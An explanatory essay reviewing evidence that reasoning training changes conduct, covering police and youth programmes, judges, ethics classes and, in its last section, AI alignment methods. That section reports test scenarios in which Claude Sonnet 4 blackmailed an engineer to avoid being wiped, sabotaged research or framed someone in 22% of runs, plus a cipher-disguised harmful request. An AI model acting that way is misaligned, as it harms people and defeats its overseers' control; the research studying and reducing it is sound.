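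In one exercise, officers describe only what a camera would record, such as a teenager running away, and leave out inferences, such as that he is guilty of something. Officers also work through about 12 scenarios in a simulator, speaking to life-size people on a screen, and afterwards trainers ask what they might have missed. About 60% of the scenarios are threatening. If nearly all had been harmless, officers might simply have learned to expect less danger.

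The trial included 2,070 officers, almost a fifth of the active force. The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of them to the course, choosing about half the officers on each shift in each unit. The course took 16 hours, in four sessions usually several weeks apart. It ran from March 2020 to February 2021, with a long break because of the pandemic. The other officers took other police courses, so the trial compares the course with ordinary training, not with extra time on patrol.

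In one of several tests four months after the course, officers watched a driver jump out of his car during a traffic stop and wrote down possible reasons. Trained officers were more likely to suggest that he needed help (about 64%, compared with 58%). In the simulator, they were about 5 percentage points more likely than untrained officers to shoot at people who posed a direct threat, but no more likely to shoot at people who did not. Caution alone would have reduced shooting in both kinds of scenario, so it doesn't explain these results, as it might those of the Paris racing case and the analysts' calibration course. However, trained officers had more practice with the simulator, which may explain part of their advantage.

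The more important results come from the department's records. In the table below, discretionary arrests are arrests an officer might make out of irritation, on charges such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer. The researchers chose these charges in advance. The p-values are in brackets.

| Outcome | Untrained officers, months 1–4 | Effect, months 1–4 | Effect, months 5–8 | Effect, months 9–12 |
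|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38.1 | −8.9 (0.051) | 0.0 (0.998) | −4.6 (0.34) |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 36.8 | −8.5 (0.048) | −9.2 (0.07) | +0.5 (0.91) |
| Days off for injury, per officer a month | 1.18 | −0.57 (0.001) | −0.10 (0.66) | +0.33 (0.16) |

In the first four months, use of force and discretionary arrests each fell by 23%, and days off for injury fell by almost half. These figures cover everyone assigned to the course, including the roughly 7% who never attended a session. Trained and untrained officers also worked the same shifts, so the comparison group may have picked up some of the lessons. Both facts would make the course look less effective than it was.

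### How firm the police results are

The 23% reduction in force comes from a small number of events. Over four months, untrained officers used force roughly 150 times and trained officers roughly 120 times. The department counts an incident once for every officer involved. The data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of 47%. Lethal force was too rare to study, with 20 incidents in a year across the whole sample.

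The effects also seem to fade. The estimated effect on force is zero in months 5 to 8, although the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared. Over the full year, force fell by 12% and discretionary arrests by 18%. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers will need refresher courses.

The strongest result, on injuries, was not in the researchers' plan. They sensibly added it to check that officers who used less force were not getting hurt, but an unplanned result needs confirming in a new trial. The injury result also supports the claim that the course pays for itself. Training cost between $807 and $864 per officer, and the reduction in injuries saved about $1,062 per officer in four months. If we take the later estimates in the table at face value, the saving over the whole year falls to about $640, which is less than the cost. The researchers had planned to treat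 complaints against officers as a main outcome, but moved them to an appendix because the data were incomplete. They found no effect on complaints.

Arrests of Black people fell by 11%, from about 2,017 to 1,795 per 1,000 officers a month, while arrests of other people hardly changed. The course included little about race. Dube and colleagues suggest that officers who consider more explanations are less likely to act on stereotypes. But charges that the researchers had classed as discretionary accounted for only 9 of the 222 fewer arrests. Arrest counts can't show how many of the other 213 would have been mistakes and how many should have been made.

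The trial is still unusually good evidence for training of this kind. It used random assignment, a large sample and the department's routine records, and Dube and colleagues published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of the more common de-escalation training, which also aims to reduce force, have had mixed results. The course has gained support elsewhere without a second trial. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) reports that an Ohio task force recommended it for the whole state in 2024, and that the state's training commission unanimously approved.

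### A ball and thirty seconds

The police course drew on earlier work with teenagers in the same city. In an exercise from Becoming a Man, a programme run by the Chicago non-profit Youth Guidance, one boy holds a ball and his partner has 30 seconds to get it from him. Nearly all the boys try force. The group leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball. They usually reply that their partner would have refused or thought them weak, but the partner usually says he would have handed it over, because it's just a ball.

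In *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, Heller, Shah and colleagues (2017) examine whether such lessons reduce crime. They theorize that teenagers in poor neighbourhoods rely on automatic responses no more than anyone else, but suffer more harm from them. A boy in a safe area can comply whenever someone asserts authority, whether a teacher tells him to sit down or a robber demands his phone. In a dangerous area, a boy who hands over his phone may become a regular target, so he learns to fight back. If he responds the same way to the teacher, he gets suspended.

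Telling him always to comply would therefore be bad advice. The programme tries to teach him to notice when his first reading of a situation might be wrong and to decide for himself which response fits.

The first trial, in 2009–10, involved 2,740 boys in 18 schools. Some were offered weekly sessions during the school day, some an after-school sports programme with similar lessons, and some both. The second trial ran from 2013 to 2015 and involved 2,064 boys in nine schools. While the programme was running, total arrests among participants fell by 28 to 35%, and arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50%. Graduation rates in the first trial rose by 12 to 19%, depending on the measure. These are relative changes, so a 19% increase would raise a graduation rate of 50% to about 60%.

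A third trial used a different curriculum with the same emphasis on slowing down. Staff at Chicago's juvenile detention centre taught it in some residential units but not others, and the researchers randomised 5,728 admissions between the two. The share of young men who returned to the centre within 18 months was 16 percentage points (21%) lower in the units that taught the curriculum, which implies roughly 60% instead of 76%. Those units also rewarded good behaviour and required their staff to have more education, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the lessons.

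Few people would dispute that fewer violent crimes and more diplomas are improvements, so this evidence is at level 4. But an arrest depends on the officer's decisions as well as the boy's. A boy who stays calm when an officer stops him may avoid an arrest that an angrier boy would get for the same conduct. Some of the fall in total arrests could therefore come from better encounters with the police rather than less crime, though that would still benefit the boys.

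### Did the boys slow down?

Adults who meet teenagers every week may help them in ways unrelated to reasoning. In survey data, the researchers found no significant effect on whether boys felt that an adult at school would help them, on self-control or on emotional intelligence, but too few students answered for the surveys to be conclusive.

Heller and colleagues' 2015 draft also describes a game that boys from the second trial played for money. Each boy believed he was playing against another student at his school. The opponent treated him unfairly, and the boy then had a chance to retaliate. Boys from the programme thought for 79% longer before they acted than the other boys did. The gap became smaller when the researchers made everybody pause and reflect, as it should if the programme had taught the boys to pause on their own. Boys from the programme took as much money from the opponent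 as the other boys did, so the programme had not simply made them more forgiving.

In the police trial, by contrast, trained officers looked at ambiguous photographs for about as long as untrained officers and then decided slightly faster. Dube and colleagues had expected them to take longer. The trained officers also recalled more details that counted against their own conclusion. The researchers suggest that these officers had already thought of the alternatives while looking at the photograph.

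The two results suggest that slowing down matters less than how people use the time. That fits the evidence on doctors, who gain little accuracy from extra seconds but did better after practice at comparing similar diseases. This interpretation also makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can now count both slower and faster decisions as signs of better thinking. The number of explanations that people consider is a more useful measure. In the police trial, trained officers listed no more explanations in total, but the ones they listed were more varied.

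### What happened when the programme grew

The effect on crime in the first trial did not last long. The Chicago Reporter's *Anti-violence program boosts academics* reports that in the year after the boys left, they were almost as likely to commit crimes as the comparison group. Their attendance and grades stayed better. If the boys had acquired a lasting habit of questioning their first reading of a situation, the reduction in crime should have lasted too. Weekly sessions may work partly as reminders, which would help explain why the police results faded after four months. The gains at school could have lasted for another reason, since a boy who passes his courses in one difficult year has fewer to repeat.

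As Becoming a Man expanded across Chicago, its average effect probably declined. In *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021) compared each school year's results with the number of boys in the programme citywide. In the later years, when the programme was much larger, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. But they also couldn't rule out that it had stayed constant, and they call the evidence of a decline suggestive but not conclusive.

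The University of Chicago researchers have now run four trials of the programme. AmeriCorps' *Preventing Youth Violence*, which summarises the evaluations, reports a 19 to 35% reduction in violent-crime involvement. That is a large effect for a programme of this length, but smaller than the 45 to 50% reduction in the first two trials. According to the summary, the results vary between samples and sometimes depend on how researchers combine the studies.

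Bhatt and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. They distinguish an intervention's scale, the number of people it reaches, from its scope, the share of a person's relevant decisions that it affects. Moving the fruit in a school cafeteria is easy everywhere, but it can only affect what children eat there. Teaching a boy to question his first reading of a situation could affect every confrontation he has, in or out of school. This teaching requires skilled counsellors, who are scarce, and wages apparently did not rise to attract more of them. No one can fully write down what a good counsellor does, either. Youth Guidance's own measures of how well its staff delivered the programme correlated only weakly with each other, and some correlated negatively.

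This is a general problem for training in reasoning. The programme with the most impressive results relied on people rather than a text, which makes it much harder to copy than a video or a handbook.

### A statistics book for civil servants

The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes an experiment that did rely on a text. Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen worked with an academy in Pakistan that trains deputy ministers, and randomly gave officials one of two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* introduces econometrics, the use of statistics to work out causes and effects from economic data. *Mindsight* is a self-help book. Both groups had to summarise their book and write about how they would use it. The comparison is fair because both groups did the same kind of work and knew that somebody cared about the result.

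*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022) reports that officials who studied econometrics scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. The value they said they placed on quantitative evidence rose by 1.32 standard deviations, and their commissioning of randomised trials rose by 300%.

These effects are unusually large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.32 standard deviations would put the average trained official ahead of about 91% of the others. By comparison, the average effect on behaviour across 76 trials of financial education was 0.10 standard deviations. The officials' stated valuation could also easily be inflated, because they had just written essays on how useful the book would be. Commissioning a trial is a more convincing outcome and would reach level 3, but if officials rarely commissioned trials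 before, a fourfold increase can still mean very few trials.

The figures come from an abstract for a cancelled conference session, and no journal appears to have published the experiment. Until other researchers can examine the data, the experiment is promising but much weaker evidence than the Chicago trials.

### Federal judges in an economics class

Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of all US federal judges attended an intensive economics course run by the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied whether the course changed the judges' decisions, using every published federal appeals court opinion from their study period and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts.

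Nobody randomly assigned the judges, and those who chose to study economics may have leaned towards its conclusions already. The researchers therefore compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. In simplified form, suppose a judge ruled against regulators in 40% of cases before attending and 50% afterwards, while judges who had not attended went from 40% to 43% over the same years. The estimated effect is

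(50 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 7 percentage points

This removes any difference between judges that stays the same over time, such as a lifelong dislike of regulation, but not a change that was already under way. A judge who was becoming more sympathetic to business might have signed up for that reason, and would have started ruling differently even without the course.

Ash and colleagues argue that this was not a serious problem, because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and had more applicants than places. Places were filled in order of application, so when a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. The results also held when the researchers adjusted for characteristics that predicted the timing. But the keenest judges may have applied first, so the order of attendance may not have been random. The evidence is stronger than the comparison of economists with other professors,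 but weaker than the police trial.

After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and issued more conservative rulings in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured weaker enforcement of antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and mergers. In criminal cases, they imposed more and longer prison sentences.

In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues put the difference in sentences at 10 months, or 20%, after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentencing in *United States v. Booker* (2005). The judges in the study had taken the course years before that decision, so the figure seems to compare judges who had attended with judges who had not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Ash and colleagues also report that judges who worked with course graduates began to use more economic language. If ideas spread in this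 way, comparing graduates with their colleagues understates the course's influence.

These level 3 results have great practical importance because the judges were deciding real cases, often years after the course, and defendants served the sentences they imposed. Of the training considered so far, this course may have changed the most consequential decisions.

### Changed decisions and better decisions

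More data of the same kind would not show whether the judges' decisions improved, because the judges learned a standard that many lawyers reject. By contrast, everyone can agree in the racing case that a team should not race when its engine is almost certain to fail, and nobody in the forecasting tournament disputed the Brier score as a measure of accuracy.

Naidu and Ash (2018), in *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, observe that legal scholars on the left tend to distrust economic arguments, understandably, because conservative foundations and political entrepreneurs created the law and economics movement. Someone who shares that distrust could read the study's results as evidence that a private institute moved the courts to the right, while a supporter of the movement could accept the same numbers and conclude that judges had begun to take costs seriously.

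Part of their disagreement is about facts. A standard economic argument holds that an offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × size of the penalty

If a thief gains $1,000 from a theft and the police catch one thief in five, a fine must exceed $5,000 for stealing to lose money on average. A judge who applies this reasoning to prison will often conclude that sentences are too short. But the argument assumes that offenders know their chance of being caught and think about a penalty that is years away. If they mostly act on impulse, as the boys in Chicago did with the ball, longer sentences will deter few of them, and a judge who reasons correctly from the model will reach a bad result.

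The rest of the disagreement is about values. Suppose a safety rule costs firms $100 million and gives workers benefits worth $80 million. A judge who looks only at the total will see a net loss of $20 million. A judge who thinks a dollar matters 1.5 times as much to a worker as to a shareholder will count the benefits as $120 million and see a net gain of $20 million. A third judge may think Congress has already decided how much safety is worth, and that judges should not do the calculation. None of the three has made a reasoning error, so a course that moved judges from the third view to the first would change their rulings without correcting a mistake.

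The cost-benefit rules in Nisbett's experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because they are about private choices. The diner with the disappointing stroganoff can judge by his own goals whether leaving was better. A judge decides for other people, whose goals conflict, so the judge's own satisfaction with a ruling doesn't show that it was right. Police work has the same problem in a milder form. Dube and colleagues scored officers' proposed responses as appropriate or inappropriate by comparing them with police trainers' answers. People who think the police use too much force, or too little, might have scored them differently. The fall in injuries is more persuasive because hardly anyone wants officers to be hurt.

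Researchers could still test the factual part of what the judges learned. Many rulings depend on predictions, such as whether prices will rise after a merger or whether a longer sentence will prevent another crime. Judges could state these predictions as probabilities before and after a course, and researchers could score them the way the Good Judgment Project scored its forecasters. If trained judges predicted better, even opponents of the movement would have to concede that the judges had learned something true. But researchers could not use the scores to decide how many months of a defendant's life a given reduction in crime is worth.

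## Ethics classes and moral behaviour

Ethics classes, like the economics course for judges, deal with standards that people dispute. So to test whether they improve conduct, researchers need an issue on which most people who have studied the arguments agree, and an act that leaves a record. Such evidence was scarce for a long time. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of students' donations. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

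### An article about meat, and the receipts

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used the ethics of eating factory-farmed meat as their test topic. Philosophers who write about it mostly agree that a typical North American should eat less of this meat, and disagree mainly about whether this is a duty. Students choose meals every day, and the campus restaurants record what they buy. Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

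The experiment involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charity. Students in the meat groups read ten pages by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed the reading for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and got a link to an optional 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The charity groups had a similar lesson on Singer's argument that people should give to charity the money they would spend on luxuries.

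Assignment was only roughly random. In spring, the researchers paired groups that met at the same hour and filled them gradually, so which group a student joined was largely a matter of chance. They couldn't do this in autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat lesson was a vegetarian.

The researchers matched 13,642 purchases to 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 51.6% to 45.3% in the meat group and went from 51.6% to 51.9% in the charity group. The estimated effect is therefore

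(45.3 − 51.6) − (51.9 − 51.6) = −6.6 percentage points

or about one meat purchase in eight. Students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so this is level 3 evidence.

The effect showed no sign of fading. In the first two weeks after the lesson, 47% of the meat group's larger purchases contained meat, compared with 45% over the whole period. Most students had their lesson in November and the receipts stopped at the end of December, so the researchers claim only that the effect lasted at least several weeks. Among the students with enough receipts to judge, the researchers found only one who had clearly become vegetarian.

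This result is less secure than the size of the sample suggests. One student's lunches are not independent of each other, and when the researchers allowed for this and for differences between the groups, the effect on larger purchases was still significant (p = 0.029), but the effect on all purchases fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). They didn't allow for students sharing a teacher, although teachers seem to have mattered. The share of students who agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59%, depending on who taught the meat lesson.

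The researchers originally planned a different test. They gave every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and 373 used it. About 10% of each group bought a meal without meat, but the test was too weak for this to count as a failure to replicate. If the lesson had cut the odds of choosing meat by about a quarter, as it did in the receipts, the share choosing meat would have fallen only from 90% to about 87%, and the margin of error was about six points.

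The charity lesson may even have backfired. Students who had read Singer's argument were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or realised for the first time how much they would have to give up.

### Film, discussion or argument?

Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel credited the change mostly to social influence, partly to the video and least to rational argument. His co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. The three tested this in a second experiment, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). In autumn 2019, 730 students in three classes read and discussed Rachels's article. Half the groups watched the video first and had 39 minutes left for discussion. The others talked for the full 50 minutes, and their teachers tried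 to keep the conversation unemotional. This time, most of the teachers ate meat.

Only 113 of these students had usable receipts, about half as many as the researchers had hoped for. They compared these 113 with 226 students who weren't taking any of the classes. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat in both experiments.

| Experiment and group | All purchases, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more, before and after |
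|---|---|---|
| 2017, charity lesson | 27.9%; 28.7% | 51.6%; 51.9% |
| 2017, meat lesson | 28.1%; 24.8% | 51.6%; 45.3% |
| 2019, no lesson | 30.7%; 30.4% | 52.0%; 53.0% |
| 2019, meat lesson without film | 29.8%; 25.1% | 50.0%; 46.8% |
| 2019, meat lesson with film | 29.6%; 20.9% | 51.4%; 36.7% |

The film made no difference to students' stated opinions. Afterwards, just over half of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether or not they had seen the film, up from a little over a third in each group. When the teachers invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid such meat for 24 hours, 36% of those who had seen the film did so, compared with 41% of the rest.

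The film may have affected what students bought. Without it, the fall in all purchases was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the fall in larger purchases could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the film isn't necessary for an effect, partly because they had preregistered the test. That is reasonable, but the fall in larger purchases was more than four times as great with the film, so the film may account for much of the effect.

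The teachers' own diets seem to have mattered less. Meat purchases fell to 23% among students of both vegetarian and meat-eating teachers. Classmates may have had more influence. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, and one teacher said a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Neither experiment separated argument from discussion, because every student in the meat lessons was supposed to read the article and talk about it. Experiments on charitable giving come closer to doing so, since their participants read a text alone at a computer. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), people read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child helped by donations, both, or an unrelated text. Schwitzgebel recalls in *Nautilus* that the stories raised donations and the arguments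 never did.

He wondered whether the arguments had simply been bad. For *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, he, Kirstan Brodie and two other colleagues therefore collected 90 arguments from many people. In a test with 2,161 participants, those who read one of the five most promising arguments gave about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than those who read an unrelated text. A second test, with 8,982 participants, compared all 90. Arguments worked better if they mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation, or stressed that a small sum does a lot of good. Answering objections, which philosophers spend much of their time on, predicted donations less well.

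An argument without a teacher, a film or a classmate can therefore change what people do. But the participants read the argument and decided how much to give in the same study, and the money was a bonus they hadn't yet received. The experiment can't show whether they would have given more a month later from their own wages.

### Other attempts to repeat the result

Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a trial by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College. Five of ten economics classes had a lesson on how meat production affects the climate and why eating less meat is healthy. The share of those students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The same team later reported a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no reversal over three years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The control classes had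 also bought more meat from the start, so the size of the effect depends on how one adjusts for that difference.

The newest replication provides weaker evidence. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, showed people in Edinburgh a 40-minute video about either the environmental harm of animal farming or renewable energy, then gave them a café voucher. Of the 22 who saw the farming video, 73% chose a meal without meat, compared with 29% of the 17 who saw the other. In Cambridge, about 20% of the students who watched a video about farming asked for a plant-based dinner, and none of the comparison group did. But students at the same Cambridge college all saw the same video, so the difference may reflect how many vegetarians each college already had. Both experiments recorded only one meal per person, and both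 were funded by the organisation that makes the farming videos.

Hankins and colleagues also cite studies in which lessons changed attitudes but not diets. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials, which found no well-validated way to reduce consumption of meat and animal products. That conclusion is disputed, and *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025) reports that two evaluators criticised the meta-analysis and wanted a more systematic approach. On balance, a class on meat probably reduces how much meat Californian students buy for a few weeks. It is much less certain that the effect lasts or would occur elsewhere.

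### Professors of ethics

If a single lesson can change what students eat, a career spent on moral arguments might change behaviour much more. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed professors in five American states and got replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They asked the professors what they thought was right and what they actually did. They also checked voting records and sent up to three emails that appeared to come from students.

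| View or conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call eating the meat of mammals bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Report eating none | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Call it bad not to be a registered organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Report having a donor symbol on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Call it bad not to answer students' emails | 83% | 83% | 85% |
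| Average replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

The emails also show that self-reports can be a poor guide to behaviour. Of 122 professors who said they answered every email from a student, only 31% replied to all three, although some later said they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised.

The published version, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014), states that ethicists did not behave significantly better than the two comparison groups on any issue. For eating meat, this is true only if ethicists had to do significantly better than both groups. Twice as many ethicists as professors outside philosophy reported eating no meat, a statistically significant difference, but the gap between ethicists and other philosophers was smaller and could be due to chance.

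Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists had stricter views than other professors but did not differ in their behaviour, or in how well it matched their views. Meat was again an exception, since ethicists were more likely to be vegetarians.

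These studies concern everyday conduct (level 3), but the American one measured only a few kinds directly, such as voting and answering emails. Its figures on meat and organ donation are self-reports. Neither study can isolate the effect of studying ethics, because the professors chose their fields. People who worry about their own behaviour might be drawn to ethics, and years of reflection might have raised their conduct to average. Students in different fields already differ before teaching starts. According to *new data on generosity of philosophy* (2012), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, 26% of first-year philosophy students at the University of Zurich gave to charity, compared with 15% of other first-years, and the philosophy students' rate did not rise as they continued their studies.

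### Does moral reasoning drive conduct?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people mostly reach moral conclusions by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. He calls the belief that reasoning governs moral judgment "the rationalist delusion", and Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, present their findings as a challenge to that belief. If Haidt is right, ethics professors should be better than other people at defending what they do, but should not behave any better. The figures on voting, emails and organ donation fit this prediction.

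Haidt's account of moral reasoning as rationalisation fits the professors' views on meat badly. If ethicists reasoned mainly to excuse their own behaviour, they should be unusually tolerant of eating meat. Instead they condemned it three times as often as professors outside philosophy. Of the ethicists who condemned it, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, which suggests that they failed to act on their judgement rather than adjusting it to excuse what they ate. Haidt could attribute the students' change of diet to the upsetting film or the influence of classmates, since he accepts that people sway each other's intuitions. The online donors are harder for him to explain, though the appeal of arguments that mention children suggests that emotion played some part there too.

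Another view is that moral reasoning changes behaviour when it ends in a specific, easy act. Rachels's article leads directly to one, ordering a lunch without meat, which students have many chances to do. The best arguments for charity were also about definite benefits at a small cost. This would explain why many students ate a little less meat and almost nobody became a vegetarian. It would also explain why a lesson changed behaviour when a career in philosophy did not, because much of a philosopher's work is too abstract to point to a particular act. The if-then plans that CFAR teaches rely on the same idea.

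Organ donation doesn't fit this view well. Registering is about as specific and easy as a moral act can be, and ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to call it bad not to register, yet they were no more likely to have registered. The students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying less meat was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. In the second, students who said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month still bought meat in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% for the others. If the argument changed purchases by changing beliefs, those beliefs should predict purchases better, unless the questionnaire measured them badly.

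Schwitzgebel has proposed that people aim to be about as moral as their peers. An ethicist may become convinced that eating meat is wrong, see that colleagues still eat it, and keep eating it too. This proposal explains the organ donation results well, along with the general pattern of stricter views but ordinary conduct among ethicists. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that it can also explain the student results. A discussion in which several classmates express doubts about eating meat changes a student's idea of what is normal, whereas a professor already knows what colleagues eat. The large differences between groups in the pledge also fit this explanation.

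But some people gave more after reading an argument alone online, where they had no peers to observe. The theory also doesn't predict that ethicists in German-speaking countries would be vegetarians more often than their colleagues, unless their peers are other ethicists. If the relevant peers can vary from case to case, the theory can fit almost any result. The questionnaires in the meat experiments had no question about what students thought their classmates ate. Including one before and after the lesson would show whether that belief changed, and whether the students whose belief changed most were the ones who bought less meat.

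## Language models trained to reason from written principles

A company that trains a language model chooses nearly everything the model learns from, whereas an ethics teacher sees students for a few hours a week and can't control what they hear from classmates. The company can also take two identical copies of a model, train only one on a set of principles, and compare their behaviour. Because the company decides which copy gets the training and neither can drop out, such experiments avoid the main weaknesses of the studies of professors and judges.

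### Examples, rewards and chains of thought

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which gives it knowledge but doesn't make it a useful assistant. They then use two other methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples of good answers and adjust it to make such answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as running a computer program's tests.

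Both methods teach through cases, and cases can fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every training example about locks, the model refuses to teach lockpicking to someone planning a burglary. The model could learn not to help burglars, or it could learn never to discuss locks, which would make it useless to an apprentice locksmith. Developers hope that written principles will determine which rule the model learns.

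Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This lets developers teach the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Deliberative alignment

Melody Guan and colleagues introduced a method for doing this in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Earlier methods used a developer's safety rules only to label or score answers, so the model had to work out the rules from the results. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in five steps:

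1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any data about safety.
2. It gives the model requests that raise safety questions, along with the relevant rules. The model writes a chain of thought that applies the rules, then an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.
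5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same grader rewards answers that follow the rules.

Step 4 deletes the rule from the prompt but keeps the reasoning about it in the training text, so the model can reproduce that reasoning reliably only if it has learned the rule.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask how to pay for a porn site without the police tracing the payment. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, notes that the cipher is probably a trick, and concludes that it should refuse. The model did this without being reminded that the policy applied, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's squash players needed a reminder to think of sample size.

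OpenAI reports that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and competitors' models. Greater caution can't explain both improvements, because it would have led o1 to refuse more harmless requests. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, including its ability to reason at length before answering, which helps a model decode a cipher regardless of the rules it has learned, so the comparison can't show how much the principles contributed. Most of this evidence is at level 1, though OpenAI also reports good results on unfamiliar safety problems (level 2).

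### A constitution that gives reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more weight on explaining its principles. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic used to train Claude on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. In January 2026, it replaced the list with an 84-page document that names Claude as its main audience (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

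Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions but tries to explain those too. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough that it could write the rules itself and act well where no rule fits. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgment instead of giving them a checklist.

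This is a claim about transfer, much like Nisbett's claim that people can learn a statistical rule in the abstract and use it on new subjects. If it is right, a model trained on reasons will behave better in unfamiliar situations than one trained on correct behaviour alone.

### Declining to blackmail, with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this prediction at Anthropic. They used fictional scenarios in which a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. In one, the agent reads in a company's emails that a man is about to wipe the agent and that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept being wiped. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

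The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations, and the assistant behaved properly in every one. For a second version, they generated the transcripts with added instructions, such as to be transparent and follow society's rules, then deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved properly in every transcript, but it more often explained why in ethical terms.

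| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, good behaviour with better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is the most direct evidence that reasons help. But the added instructions probably changed other things too, not just the reasons, because they also told the assistant to object openly to unfair rules and leave final decisions to people. In one of the published transcripts, the assistant plans to document a problem and raise it through the proper channels. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better examples of what to do instead of cheating.

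The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. In this training, the model had no tools and never faced a temptation itself, yet it behaved about as well as the model trained on 28 times as much text about temptations. This result shows clear transfer to a new kind of problem (level 2). It is also better than one might expect from the ethics professors, who give moral advice professionally but behave much like their colleagues.

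The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, only slightly less often than with no extra training. Discussing ethics with users had very little effect by itself.

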